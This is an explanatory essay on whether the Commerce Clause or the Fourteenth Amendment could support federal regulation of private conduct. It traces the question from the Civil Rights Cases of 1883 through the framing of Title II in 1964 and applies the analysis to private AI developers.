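# The Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment as bases for federal power over private conduct, from civil rights law to AI developers

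## The two powers and the question about AI developers

Congress has relied on two parts of the United States Constitution, the Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment, to regulate how private people and businesses behave. The Commerce Clause, part of the original Constitution, lets Congress regulate trade that crosses state or national borders. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and lets Congress enforce that ban. In 1883 the Supreme Court held that this enforcement power did not let Congress outlaw racial discrimination by private businesses, and when Congress outlawed such discrimination again in 1964, it relied mainly on the Commerce Clause. Supporters of a federal regulator for the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence face a similar choice between the two powers, because those companies are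 also private.

### Why every federal law needs a basis

A state legislature can pass a law on almost any subject unless something forbids it. Lawyers call this general power the police power. Congress lacks it and has only the powers that the Constitution expressly grants, called enumerated powers. Most are listed in Article I, Section 8, including the powers to tax, regulate commerce, coin money, grant patents and raise armies. As the Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), "Every law enacted by Congress must be based on one or more" of its enumerated powers. The clause that supports a law is called its legal basis.

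The requirement that an enumerated power support a federal law is separate from the prohibitions most people have in mind when they call a law unconstitutional, such as the Bill of Rights' ban on laws that abridge free speech. As Chief Justice John Roberts explained in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), a prohibition matters only once Congress has some power to act. A federal law that violates no prohibition still fails if no enumerated power supports it.

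That case also shows that a law defended under the wrong power fails only if no other power supports it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to carry health insurance or make a payment to the government. The government first defended this as a regulation of commerce, arguing that uninsured people still use hospitals and that this raises everyone else's premiums (by over $1,000 a year for the average family policy, by Congress's estimate). Five justices rejected the argument because the commerce power does not let Congress compel people who are not buying a product to buy it. The government also argued that the payment worked as a tax. Although the Act called it a "penalty", a different set of five justices accepted this argument, and the mandate survived only on that basis. Roberts was the only member of both majorities. Ginsburg (2012), in *Florida v. Department of Health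 and Human Services*, a companion case, would have upheld the mandate on either ground.

Since January 2011, the House of Representatives has required any member who introduces a bill or joint resolution to attach a statement citing the constitutional power behind it "as specifically as practicable", according to Novak's *Constitutional Authority Statements and the Powers of Congress* (2023). The Senate has no such rule. The House rule is weak. One of the five model statements that the House Rules Committee circulated cites the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states and grants Congress none. The Clerk of the House checks that a statement is present but does not judge whether it is adequate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Authority Statements and Repeal Legislation* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, though a judge may treat it as evidence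 of what Congress intended. The Congressional Research Service reviewed 2,047 bills and joint resolutions from two recent Congresses and found that the largest group, 654, cited Article I, Section 8 as a whole, which does little to identify a specific power. Another 500 citations were to the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress choose suitable means for carrying out its other powers but which courts do not accept as a basis on its own.

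### The two texts

The Commerce Clause lets Congress "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States ...". This power does not depend on who is doing the trading. Congress can regulate a railroad, a shopkeeper or a farmer without going through a state government, as long as their business has the right connection to commerce.

The Fourteenth Amendment is worded differently. Section 1 begins its prohibitions with "No State shall", and the last of them, the Equal Protection Clause, forbids a state to "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws". Section 5 gives Congress the power to "enforce" the amendment by "appropriate legislation", known as the enforcement power. Because Section 1 binds states, Congress has nothing to enforce unless a state is involved in some way. Courts call this requirement state action, and it covers conduct by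 a government or by a private party whom the courts treat as one. The Supreme Court said in *Morrison*, quoting one of its decisions from 1948, that the amendment "erects no shield against merely private conduct, however discriminatory or wrongful".

Congress can use the enforcement power to forbid some conduct that the Constitution itself does not forbid, and to intrude on matters that states otherwise control. But the legislation must be "corrective", a word the Court took from its 1883 ruling, meaning that it must counteract what a state or its officers do. Since *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Court has also required "congruence and proportionality" between the wrong and the remedy. Neither condition applies to the commerce power. Disputes over that power mostly concern how closely an activity must be connected to interstate commerce.

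### What counts as commerce

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995) sorted the things Congress may regulate under the clause into three categories.

One thing Congress may regulate under the Commerce Clause is the channels of interstate commerce, the routes along which trade moves. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Regulate Interstate Commerce* (2021) counts highways, waterways, railroads, airspace and telecommunication networks among them. Congress may keep harmful uses off these routes even when the harm has nothing to do with trade. For instance, a federal appeals court upheld the law used to charge a man who travelled the interstate highways burning churches in four states.

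Congress may also regulate the instrumentalities of commerce, such as aircraft and trains, and the people and goods they carry. It may protect them even from entirely local threats, so it can make stealing from an interstate shipment a federal crime.

The remaining category is the most flexible. Under the substantial effects test, Congress may regulate local economic activity that, taken together, substantially affects interstate commerce. The standard example is Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who grew 23 acres of wheat, about 12 more than his federal allotment. He sold part of his crop, fed part to his animals and ground some into flour for home use. A farmer who eats his own wheat does not buy any. One farmer doing this makes no difference to the national price, but if many do, demand falls. In 1942 the Court ruled against Filburn, holding that Congress could consider the combined effect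 of all such farmers.

Nearly anything affects the economy if one adds up enough of it, so the test needs a limit, and the Supreme Court set one in *Lopez*. A student in San Antonio had carried a handgun into his high school, and federal prosecutors charged him under a 1990 law against guns in school zones. The government argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that they disrupt lessons, which eventually makes the workforce less productive. The Court struck the law down because having a gun near a school was not an economic activity, and because the government's reasoning would also let Congress regulate marriage and child custody.

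The law also lacked a jurisdictional element, meaning words that limit a statute to persons or acts with a stated link to interstate or foreign commerce. Congress later added one, so the ban now applies only to a gun that has moved in or otherwise affects such commerce, and prosecutors must prove that link in each case. Lower courts have generally upheld the amended law, the Congressional Research Service reports, though the Supreme Court has not reviewed it. The amended ban probably still covers most of the same guns, since many cross a state line between the factory and the owner. A jurisdictional element does not guarantee that courts will uphold a law, because they also consider whether the activity is economic, whether Congress made findings about its effects, and how many steps separate it from interstate trade.

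### One restaurant under each power

Suppose a small-town restaurant owner turns away a customer for being Black, and a federal law forbids this. Under either power, the government has to prove that the refusal happened and that race was the reason. What else it has to prove depends on which power Congress used to pass the law.

If the law rests on the commerce power, the government needs a link between the restaurant and interstate trade. Running a restaurant is plainly an economic activity, so the problem that defeated the school-zone law does not arise. If the statute has a jurisdictional element, the government must prove the link the statute names, for example that the restaurant serves travellers from other states or buys food from out of state. It does not have to show that this one refusal caused anyone in another state a financial loss. The Supreme Court noted in *Lopez* that when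 a general law bears a substantial relation to commerce, it does not matter how small a single instance is. The state government's conduct is also irrelevant. Eisenberg's encyclopedia entry, *Civil Rights Act of 1964*, likewise explains that the state action requirement limits the enforcement power but not the commerce power. Congress wrote Title II of the 1964 Act, which bans discrimination in restaurants and hotels, with that difference in mind.

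If the law rests on the Fourteenth Amendment, where the food came from is irrelevant, and the government has to show that a state or local government was involved in the discrimination. A city ordinance requiring separate dining rooms would be enough, as would a county running the restaurant itself. If the owner acted alone and out of his own prejudice, the case fails, even with clear proof of what he did to the customer.

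The Fourteenth Amendment is about equality, which the customer has been denied. Oddly, it does not reach the owner, while the Commerce Clause does, through his suppliers and his other customers.

### Which power would reach an AI developer?

Most AI developers, like the restaurant owner, are private parties. Bills in Congress usually single out frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and define them by computing power, revenue or spending. Which power would let Congress regulate them?

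The state action requirement also limits equal protection claims here. If a private bank uses a private company's model to screen loan applications, and the model turns down Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances, there is no state action. If a county welfare office uses the model, the state action is the county's, and the developer is still a private supplier unless a court finds reason to treat it as part of the government.

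Commerce looks more natural. A company that sells access to a model over the internet is using a channel of commerce and has customers in many states. The harder case is a company that trains a model in one state and keeps it for its own staff. Filburn's example suggests that the lack of a sale need not matter. On the other hand, a regulator who worries that the model might help somebody build a weapon is not obviously regulating a market, and *Lopez* left courts wary of long chains of reasoning that lead from a danger to the economy. (The student in *Lopez*, it should be said, was not running a business.)

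People also cite national security as a basis for federal power. Novak counts six clauses in Article I, Section 8 that deal with war and the military, and the Commerce Clause extends to trade with foreign nations, but no clause of the Constitution grants a power called "national security."

The constitutional basis of a federal law also affects whether it can override state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, which is called preemption. For example, if federal law forbids a maker of generic drugs to change an approved label, a state cannot hold the maker liable for failing to add a warning. The Supreme Court set two conditions for preemption in *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018). The federal law must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and the Supremacy Clause does not count as one. It must also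 regulate private actors, since Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. The Court treats a 1978 statute as meeting the second condition because it gives airlines a right to be free of state rules on their rates, even though it is worded as a command that no state "shall enact or enforce" such rules. A federal law to keep states from regulating AI developers would have to meet both conditions.

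### Congress's power and a regulator's authority

The Secretary of Agriculture penalized Filburn, and the penalty was valid only if two things were true. Congress needed the power to limit wheat that a farmer grew for his own use, and the Secretary needed statutory authority, which is the power that an act of Congress gives to an agency or to the president. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938 gave the Secretary that authority.

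A statute may purport to give an agency a power that Congress does not have, or it may use only part of the power Congress has. In *United States v. Bass* (1971), which the Supreme Court later discussed in *Lopez*, the Court set aside a man's conviction under a federal law against felons having guns. It read the law as requiring a link to interstate commerce, which prosecutors had not shown. The Court left open whether Congress could have banned possession without such a link.

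Congress may delegate decisions to an agency if it gives the agency what courts call an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has done so on a large scale for a century. But Congress must pass a statute to do this. An agency cannot license AI models just because the Constitution would allow Congress to create a licensing system. Likewise, a president's order that developers report on their models is binding only if a statute or the president's independent constitutional authority supports it.

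Public argument about AI often confuses a lack of constitutional power with a lack of legislation. The complaint that Washington "has no authority" over AI companies may mean that the Constitution does not let Congress regulate them, or only that Congress has not yet passed a law authorizing an agency to do so. Congress can solve the second problem by passing an ordinary law, but the first would require a different constitutional basis, if there is one.

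## The Civil Rights Cases of 1883

In 1870 Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts proposed a federal ban on racial discrimination in public schools, churches, hotels and theaters. Congress ignored the bill. As Tushnet explains in *Civil Rights Act of 1875*, ending segregated schools went well beyond what voters would support. The law Congress passed on March 1, 1875, kept the ban for hotels and theaters but dropped it for schools and churches. Eight years later the Supreme Court struck down the central part of that law in the Civil Rights Cases, five cases it decided together. The state action rule existed before 1883, but later courts have usually traced it to this decision.

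### The act and the five disputes

Section 1 of the act gave "all persons within the jurisdiction of the United States" the right to equal treatment at inns, theaters and other places of entertainment, and on public transport by land or water. It allowed only conditions that were set by law and applied alike to citizens of every race and color.

The penalties in the Civil Rights Act of 1875 were heavy for the time. The *Brief for the United States* (Devens and Smith, 1879) reprints them in full. Anyone who denied a citizen equal service owed that person $500. The denial was also a crime, punishable by a fine of $500 to $1,000 or a jail term of 30 days to a year. A victim could sue under the Act or under state law, but not both. Congress evidently expected federal prosecutors to be reluctant to enforce the Act, because a prosecutor who willfully failed to bring a case also owed the victim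 $500 and faced a fine of at least $1,000.

Four of the five disputes were criminal prosecutions. In Kansas, Murray Stanley refused to serve Bird Gee supper at his inn. In Missouri, Samuel Nichols turned a traveler named W. H. R. Agee away from the Nichols House. Michael Ryan, the doorkeeper at Maguire's theater in San Francisco, refused to admit George Tyler, who had paid a dollar for a good seat. The fourth prosecution, of Singleton, concerned the Grand Opera House in New York.

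*A Lost World* (François, 2021) reconstructs the fifth dispute, a private lawsuit against a railroad, from the trial record. Sallie Robinson, born into slavery in Tennessee in about 1851, boarded a night train at Grand Junction, Tennessee, in May 1879 with a first-class ticket to Lynchburg, Virginia. The conductor took her roughly by the arm and sent her to the smoking car, where she stayed until the next stop. He later testified that he had mistaken her light-skinned nephew for a white man and so suspected that she was a prostitute. The judge told the jury that the act did not apply if the conductor had any motive other than race. He refused to add that a suspicion based on her color counted as a racial motive, and the jury found for the railroad. Both sides had assumed at trial that the act was valid.

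### Bradley's argument

Justice Joseph Bradley, writing for eight of the nine justices, began with the wording of the Fourteenth Amendment, whose prohibitions bind states. In a passage that François quotes, he wrote, "Individual invasion of individual rights is not the subject-matter of the amendment."

He concluded from this that Congress's enforcement power under Section 5 allows it to counteract a discriminatory state law, or discrimination by an official acting on the state's behalf, but not to regulate private dealings that involve neither.

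Another section of the same act made it a crime to keep citizens off juries because of race, and the Court had upheld it in 1880 in a case about a state officer who chose jurors. Solicitor General Phillips (1882) relied on that case in his *Brief for the United States*, but conceded that the sections on inns and trains were not limited to agents of the state. An innkeeper who turned a guest away broke the law, whatever state law required of him.

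Bradley also objected that such a power would let Congress "take the place of the State legislatures", as Milestone Documents' *Civil Rights Cases* recounts. The sentence of the amendment that forbids states to deny equal protection also forbids them to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. If the equal protection clause let Congress regulate how innkeepers treat guests, the due process clause would seem to let it write the ordinary law of theft, contracts and assault. Congress would then have something close to the police power that the Constitution leaves to the states.

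François points out that the Court had already said much the same in 1876, in 1880 and earlier in 1883. The 1876 case, *United States v. Cruikshank*, arose from the massacre of Black citizens at Colfax, Louisiana, and the Court held that the amendment gave Congress no general power to punish private violence. In the Civil Rights Cases, the Court applied the rule to a major statute, and later courts usually quote passages from that decision.

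### The argument from slavery

The government could also rely on the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865 and whose ban is not limited to states. Bradley accepted that Congress could enforce it directly against private people, and that this power extended to "all badges and incidents of slavery", meaning the legal disabilities that went with being enslaved.

Phillips argued that exclusion from inns and trains was one of these. Slavery depended on controlling movement, and slave law treated "locomotion" as running away and "entertainment" as harboring. He cited an 1846 Missouri case in which a steamboat captain had carried a man whose free papers appeared genuine. The captain had questioned him several times on the voyage, but the man was in fact a slave, and the courts made the captain pay the owner.

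Phillips conceded that the amendment was aimed at an institution and not at scattered private wrongs. But he said that innkeepers and railroads tend to act on the opinions of their community, and that those opinions can become law. Congress could therefore stop the practice before it became an institution again.

Bradley was unpersuaded. He thought that a refusal of service was an ordinary civil wrong for state law to remedy, and that it would be "running the slavery argument into the ground" to apply it to every act of discrimination. He added that a man who has emerged from slavery must at some stage become "a mere citizen" and cease to be "the special favorite of the laws". (The Court read the Thirteenth Amendment much more generously in 1968.)

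### Harlan's dissent

Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, began by noting that the Court had let Congress protect the rights of slaveholders. The original Constitution recognized a master's right to recover a slave who escaped to another state, but no clause expressly gave Congress power to enforce it. Congress passed fugitive slave laws anyway, and in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) the Court upheld its power to do so, reasoning that a national right implies a national power to protect it. Harlan asked why Congress should have less power to protect freedom, when the new amendments expressly gave it that power. In his view the Thirteenth Amendment had "established and decreed universal civil freedom", and Congress could protect the rights that came with it.

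Harlan also read the Fourteenth Amendment differently. Its first sentence makes everyone born or naturalized in the United States, and subject to its jurisdiction, a citizen of the nation and of the state where they live. That sentence confers a status and is not worded as a limit on states. Section 5 lets Congress enforce "the provisions of this article", and Harlan took that to mean all of them, including this one. He argued that citizenship carried a right to be free of racial discrimination in civil rights, and that Congress could protect this right against anyone.

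Even if state action was necessary, Harlan thought it was present. Railroads, inns and licensed theaters served the public under legal duties, so he was willing to treat their owners as agents of the state. The government had made a version of this argument. Phillips compared innkeepers to public officers because the law required them to take in travelers, and Devens and Smith stressed that inns and theaters operated under licenses.

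Harlan disputed the claim that Black Americans had been special favorites of the law. He replied that the act protected citizens of every race and that its purpose was "to enable the black race to take the rank of mere citizens."

### Was Bradley right?

Bradley's reading of the Equal Protection Clause fits its wording well, but his argument is weaker for the citizenship sentence, which does not begin "No State shall". Harlan's argument also had a gap, because in the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873) the Court had limited the privileges of national citizenship to a short list, which included rights arising from the Constitution itself. Equal service at an inn was not clearly on that list, so Harlan needed the Court to accept a broader idea of citizenship than it had ten years earlier.

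The comparison with fugitive slaves is more damaging, at least to the Thirteenth Amendment half of the opinion. Bradley's defenders can distinguish the Fourteenth Amendment from the old fugitive slave clause because the amendment singles out states and the clause did not, but the Thirteenth Amendment does not single out states either. Bradley therefore had to answer that a refusal of service was too remote from slavery. That was a historical judgment, and Phillips had given him a good deal of evidence against it.

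Critics have also appealed to what Congress meant in 1866. Devens and Smith quoted several members who described the Fourteenth Amendment as a way to put the Civil Rights Act of 1866 beyond constitutional doubt. This is decent evidence that Congress wanted to secure that act, but the act dealt with matters such as contracts, property and access to courts, and had no provision about inns. Historians, beginning with Michael Les Benedict, have come to doubt that most Republicans of the period wanted a dominant national government. Senator Howe of Wisconsin, whom Devens and Smith quoted, was sure that the amendment had transferred control over citizens to Washington, and said that the draftsman was to blame if it had not.

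In hindsight, the weakest part of Bradley's opinion is his assumption that every state already required innkeepers to accept well-behaved guests. He therefore considered the refusal of a room, in words quoted in the Federal Bar Council Quarterly's *The Supreme Court Gets It Wrong Again* (2021), "presumably subject to redress by these laws until the contrary appears". At the time, one Memphis newspaper predicted that the end of the act would "clear the way" for fair treatment of Black citizens. In the following decades, Southern states instead wrote segregation into their statutes, much as Phillips had feared.

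If Bradley presumed that states would protect Black customers, some scholars reason, perhaps Congress could step in where they did not. *The Civil Rights Act and the Civil Rights Cases* (1992) cites two writers with roughly this view. Laurent Frantz argued that the decision left Congress able to reach private conduct in some circumstances, and Alan Madry found in it a duty on states to protect fundamental rights. The reading is plausible, but it would not have saved the 1875 act, which applied everywhere, whether or not a state had failed to protect anyone.

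An encyclopedia entry, *Civil Rights Cases 109 U.S. 3 (1883)*, calls the ruling one of the most fateful decisions in American history and holds that it reinforced racist attitudes and crippled Section 5. The damage to Section 5 is plain enough, since the Court was still relying on the decision in 2000. It is harder to establish that the ruling reinforced racist attitudes. According to François, white-owned newspapers in both the North and the South approved of it almost unanimously, which suggests that those attitudes already existed.

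### What the Court left open about commerce

Bradley's few remarks about powers outside the new amendments are hard to reconcile. He wrote that "no one will contend" that Congress could have passed the act before those amendments. Read alone, that would rule out the commerce power, which dates from 1789. But he also said that Congress had not "conceived" these sections as a regulation of commerce, and he therefore declined to decide whether Congress could use the commerce power to regulate passengers' rights on conveyances that cross state lines. The Supreme Court's 1964 opinion in *Heart of Atlanta Motel*, as reproduced by FindLaw, compares the two remarks and concludes that the 1883 Court had not fully considered the question.

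Bradley also wrote, incorrectly, that "no other ground of authority" for the act had been suggested (quoted in Kloster 2014, *Heart of Atlanta Motel*). Robinson's brief, *Statement of Case, Assignment of Errors, and Brief for Plaintiffs in Error*, filed for the Court's 1882 term, named the Commerce Clause as a basis for the act independent of the Fourteenth Amendment. Devens and Smith had also called inns "essential instrumentalities" of commerce, but they gave the point only one sentence. By 1882 the government had dropped the argument, and Phillips told the Court that the act's validity was understood to depend on the two amendments.

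Robinson made a good argument from *Hall v. DeCuir*. In that case, decided a few years earlier, the Court struck down a Louisiana law against racial discrimination by carriers. The passenger was travelling only within Louisiana, but the steamboat ran on to Mississippi, so the Court treated the law as an attempt to regulate interstate commerce. Robinson argued that if Louisiana could not pass such a law because the subject belonged to Congress, then Congress must be able to pass it.

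The majority did not answer this, which left passengers like her in an odd position. Bradley sent victims of discrimination to the states for a remedy, but the Court had just stopped a state from providing one by statute on a boat that crossed state lines. Harlan noted that Robinson was travelling from Tennessee to Virginia and asked whether the act might not be upheld "as applicable at least to commerce between the States", even though it did not claim to rest on that power.

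Bradley had reserved a narrower question than the one Congress would face in the 1960s. He spoke of conveyances passing between states, which were the easy case in 1883. François notes that the Court did not develop the substantial effects test until 1937, and that lawyers of Bradley's day would have considered a theater in San Francisco well outside the commerce power.

### Why the courts could not save part of the act

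Harlan suggested keeping the act in force for interstate travel and giving up the rest. Thirty years later a Black passenger made a similar argument, and the Supreme Court rejected it and explained why it could not work.

The plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Butts v. Merchants & Miners Transportation Co.* (1913) had bought first-class steamship tickets from Boston to Norfolk, Virginia, and back. The company gave her a cabin on the lower deck and made her eat at a second table, after the white passengers. She counted twelve acts of discrimination and sought $500 for each. Her lawyer accepted the 1883 decision and argued only that the act remained valid where Congress does not share power with a state, such as in the District of Columbia, in the territories, and on American ships on the high seas. Bradley had expressly left open whether the act was valid in the territories and the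 District.

The Court ruled against her without denying that Congress could have passed a law for those places. Congress had used one phrase, "within the jurisdiction of the United States", to cover every inn, train and ship in the country, so the act had no separate clause about ships or territories that the Court could keep after removing the invalid part. To save the act, the justices would have had to add a limit that Congress had left out, and they were especially unwilling to do that to a law that imposed criminal penalties. They contrasted the act with a 1906 law on employers' liability, which covered railroads in the territories and railroads between states in separate provisions. The Court had upheld the provision on territories after striking down the other one.

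The Court also addressed the commerce power in one sentence. It said the 1883 decision had held that the act drew no support from that power, because the act's preamble and terms showed that Congress had not been using it. This was firmer than Bradley's original remark, but it still concerned only the 1875 act and not what Congress could do under the commerce power.

The wording of the 1875 act mattered because it covered Robinson's journey to Virginia and Tyler's theater seat in the same words, and under the law of the time the commerce power could support only the first. The *Butts* opinion quoted an 1879 trademark decision for the point that if a law can be valid only as a regulation of commerce, courts expect to find that limit in its text or its essential nature. Congress could supply such a limit, but only by passing a new law. In 2012, by contrast, the Court could uphold the health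 insurance mandate as a tax, even though Congress had called the payment a penalty, because the whole payment fell within the taxing power.

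## How Congress chose a basis for Title II, 1963–64

On June 19, 1963, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to guarantee all citizens equal access to hotels, restaurants, places of amusement and shops. The Supreme Court had never overruled its 1883 decision, so a copy of the 1875 act would probably have failed again. But the commerce power was much broader than when Sallie Robinson's lawyers tried to rely on it, and the administration based Title II, the public accommodations part of its civil rights bill, mainly on that power. Several supporters of the bill thought this was the wrong choice.

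### The commerce power after 1937

The growth began with *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* (1937). A steel company argued that the federal right to form unions could not apply in its mills, because manufacturing is local and interrupts the flow of commerce. The Court replied that a strike at the mills could stop that flow, and that Congress could protect interstate trade from such a danger even if it arose inside one state. But the Court also said that Congress could not regulate effects so "indirect and remote" that doing so would erase the difference between national and local matters, and it called this a question of degree.

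In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court upheld a law that barred goods from interstate trade if the workers who made them earned too little or worked too long. It held that courts may not question Congress's motive for regulating commerce. It also refused to treat small producers differently, since many small competitors together can have a large effect.

The next year, Roscoe Filburn lost his case over 239 bushels of wheat. The Court accepted that his effect on demand might be "trivial by itself", but counted it together with the effects of other farmers like him. It added that Congress, which was trying to raise the price of wheat, may regulate to stimulate trade as well as to restrict it.

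The Senate Commerce Committee's *Civil Rights Public Accommodations* (1964), an appendix to its hearings, includes a report in which the New York City Bar Association applied these cases to segregated businesses. One lunch counter that turns away Black travelers has no measurable effect on interstate travel, but thousands together do, and under *Wickard v. Filburn* Congress may regulate each one. The bar also cited an even smaller example than Filburn's wheat, in which the Court applied federal wage law to a newspaper that mailed only 45 of its roughly 9,000 copies out of state.

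Congress had also used the commerce power for moral ends before. In 1903 the Court upheld a ban on carrying lottery tickets across state lines, and in 1913 it upheld a ban on transporting women for prostitution. In 1917 it applied the prostitution law to a case that involved no commercial prostitution.

### Segregation on trains and buses

By 1963, federal officials and courts had been using commerce law against racial discrimination in transport for decades. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads and later buses, ruled on a complaint about such discrimination in 1887, four years after the Civil Rights Cases.

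In *Morgan v. Virginia* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made bus companies separate passengers by race, because the law burdened interstate travel. *Hall v. DeCuir* had used much the same reasoning in the 1870s to strike down a law against discrimination, so the argument could defeat civil rights laws as well as segregation laws. In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), the Court held that a railroad violated the Interstate Commerce Act by giving Black passengers only one table in the dining car, behind a curtain. The Act forbade railroads to subject passengers to unreasonable disadvantage.

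*Boynton v. Virginia* (1960) was the closest precedent for Title II. Police had arrested a Black law student for refusing to leave the white section of a restaurant in a Richmond bus terminal. The bus company did not own the restaurant, but the Court held that the restaurant had to serve him without discrimination because it operated as part of the company's service to interstate passengers. If Congress could protect bus passengers at a terminal restaurant, it could presumably also protect motorists at a highway restaurant.

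None of these cases settled whether Title II was valid. They involved carriers and businesses working closely with them, roughly the area Bradley had left open in 1883. To justify covering an ordinary restaurant or theater, supporters also needed the reasoning from the steel mill and wheat cases.

### The competing bills

The administration's bill was S. 1731 in the Senate and H.R. 7152 in the House. Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield also introduced its public accommodations provisions separately, as S. 1732.

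Title II opened with nine findings, seven of them about commerce. They described Black travelers who drove far out of their way to find a bed or a meal, organizations that would not hold conventions in segregated cities, and skilled workers who refused jobs there. They also described how films and touring performers lost part of their audience, and how shops sold fewer goods from other states when Black customers stayed away.

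Another finding was meant to bring in the Fourteenth Amendment. It asserted that state authorities "encouraged, fostered, or tolerated" the discrimination everywhere it occurred, by licensing and protecting the businesses, and that the practice therefore took on "the character of action by the States". The bill named the Fourteenth Amendment as a source of power, but the sections that imposed duties on businesses relied only on commerce, as the New York City Bar Association pointed out.

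Two other bills relied on the Fourteenth Amendment alone. Senators Thomas Dodd and John Sherman Cooper proposed to forbid discrimination in public accommodations "conducted under a State license". A similar bill by Representative John Lindsay of New York covered businesses "authorized by a State". The idea that a state license brings a business under the amendment goes back to Harlan's dissent in 1883, and Justice William O. Douglas had revived it in two recent opinions.

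The bar saw serious problems with this. No court had yet held that a license alone turns a private owner's conduct into state action. Coverage would also vary with local licensing rules, and a town could exempt its restaurants from the federal law by no longer licensing them. The bar suggested instead borrowing language from an 1871 civil rights law to cover discrimination "under color of" a state law or of a custom with the force of law. The 1883 Court had mentioned, with apparent approval, a criminal statute worded in much the same way.

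### Should equality depend on trade?

Attorney General Robert Kennedy told the Senate Commerce Committee that he thought either power would support the bill, but that the 1883 decision made the Fourteenth Amendment the riskier basis. In a letter that December, Burke Marshall, who ran the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, also claimed "clear constitutional authority" under both powers.

Senator Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, supported a federal ban but disliked this approach. He thought equal service was a right of citizenship and should not depend on whether a business was in interstate commerce. Gerald Gunther, a constitutional scholar at Stanford, made a related objection in a letter to the Justice Department, calling the use of the Commerce Clause an "end-run". He argued that the bill's purpose had little to do with commerce and that Congress should rely on the Fourteenth Amendment,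 which was written to deal with racial inequality.

Paul Freund of Harvard and Herbert Wechsler of Columbia defended the commerce basis. Freund was one of 35 law professors and deans who signed a joint letter to the Senate committee. They accepted that the Fourteenth Amendment might support the law for "many, and perhaps all" of the businesses it covered, but warned that relying on the amendment alone would create legal risks that Congress could avoid by also using the commerce power. They thought Congress should vote on the bill's merits and leave the government's lawyers free to defend it on any available ground.

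Other professors disagreed about which power to emphasize. In July the Harvard Crimson interviewed three at Harvard, who all supported the administration. According to Roberts, in *Three Professors Support Kennedy On Civil Rights*, two clearly preferred the commerce power. The third, Arthur Sutherland, wanted the government to use "every conceivable constitutional power". Thomas Emerson of Yale was more optimistic about the Fourteenth Amendment, telling Senator Jacob Javits that law and circumstances had changed so much in eighty years that the Court would now uphold such a law under Section 5 as well.

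Gunther was surely right about the motive. The Commerce Committee's report on S. 1732 said the bill's object was to vindicate "the deprivation of personal dignity that surely accompanies denials of equal ...". Reba Graham Rasor (1965), in *Regulation of Public Accommodations Via the Commerce Clause*, conceded that an honest supporter of the new law could hardly deny that the regulated activities were local or that the real aim was to enlarge the rights of certain groups. But she thought the Court had long since stopped treating either point as a constitutional objection, and after *Darby* and *Wickard* that is hard to dispute.

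Segregation also did real economic harm. Senator Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota, who led the bill's supporters in the Senate, compared a travel guide for Black motorists with one for people traveling with dogs. In Charleston, South Carolina, he found ten places where a dog could stay and none where a Black guest could. In the same speech, he argued that segregation kept skilled workers and investment out of whole regions, and he regarded the commerce power as "not merely a legal device". *The Civil Rights Act of 1964*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, excerpts the speech along with those of his opponents.

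This evidence is strongest for hotels and roadside restaurants and weaker for a neighborhood diner whose customers all live nearby. For such diners, the bill's supporters had to argue that segregation reduced sales and therefore purchases from other states. That argument is plausible in the aggregate, but it is only distantly related to the injury to the person turned away.

Opponents of the bill attacked both bases. Representative Edwin Willis of Louisiana said that the earlier commerce cases concerned things like corn and wheat, which people can see, measure and ship, whereas this bill regulated "habits, customs, human behavior, morals, or attitudes". He guessed that nobody had defended the 1875 act under the Commerce Clause because that argument was even weaker than the one from the Fourteenth Amendment. Robinson's lawyers had in fact made the commerce argument. Senator John Sparkman of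 Alabama noted that the amendment's prohibitions still began with "No State shall". He said that words reaching private individuals were absent in 1883 and "have not been scribbled in the margin in the meantime".

John Cutts, from the University of South Carolina's law school, agreed with Gunther that the Fourteenth Amendment was the part of the Constitution that dealt with racial discrimination, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that because the amendment reached only state action, Congress could not get around that limit by using a more general power and would have to propose a new amendment. But a limit on one power does not ordinarily restrict another. The Fourteenth Amendment gives Congress the power to enforce its terms, and nothing in it takes away the power over commerce that Congress already had.

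The New York City bar called the two powers "complementary and not competitive". It cited earlier laws that the Court had upheld on several grounds, including a tariff that rested on both the taxing power and the power over foreign commerce. Listing a second power has little downside and can save a law if the first one fails, as happened in 2012 when the Court upheld the health insurance mandate under the taxing power.

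### The sit-in cases

The sit-ins made the scope of the Fourteenth Amendment unusually uncertain in 1963. Since 1960, Black students across the South had been sitting at lunch counters that refused to serve them. Owners asked them to leave and called the police, and state courts convicted them of trespass or similar offenses. The students argued that a state denies equal protection when it arrests and punishes people to enforce a private owner's racial policy. *The Supreme Court and the Sit-In Cases* (2007) recounts that the state action requirement was an obstacle to this argument.

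The argument for basing Title II on the Fourteenth Amendment had a precedent in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), where the Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce private agreements against selling homes to Black buyers. If the same rule applied to trespass, almost any owner who relied on the police to keep out Black customers would involve the state in the discrimination. Congress could then have based most of Title II on its power to enforce the amendment.

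The Court repeatedly decided cases on narrower grounds. In *Peterson v. Greenville*, a month before Kennedy sent his bill to Congress, it threw out the convictions of ten young people who had sat at a store's lunch counter in South Carolina. A city ordinance required segregated seating. The state argued that the manager would have excluded them even without it, but the Court held that the ordinance had taken the decision out of the sphere of private choice. In *Lombard v. Louisiana*, the same day, New Orleans had no such ordinance, but city officials had publicly announced that they would not permit sit-ins, and the Court treated this as equivalent to an ordinance. Earlier cases had applied the amendment to private restaurants that leased space in a city airport and in a state agency's parking building.

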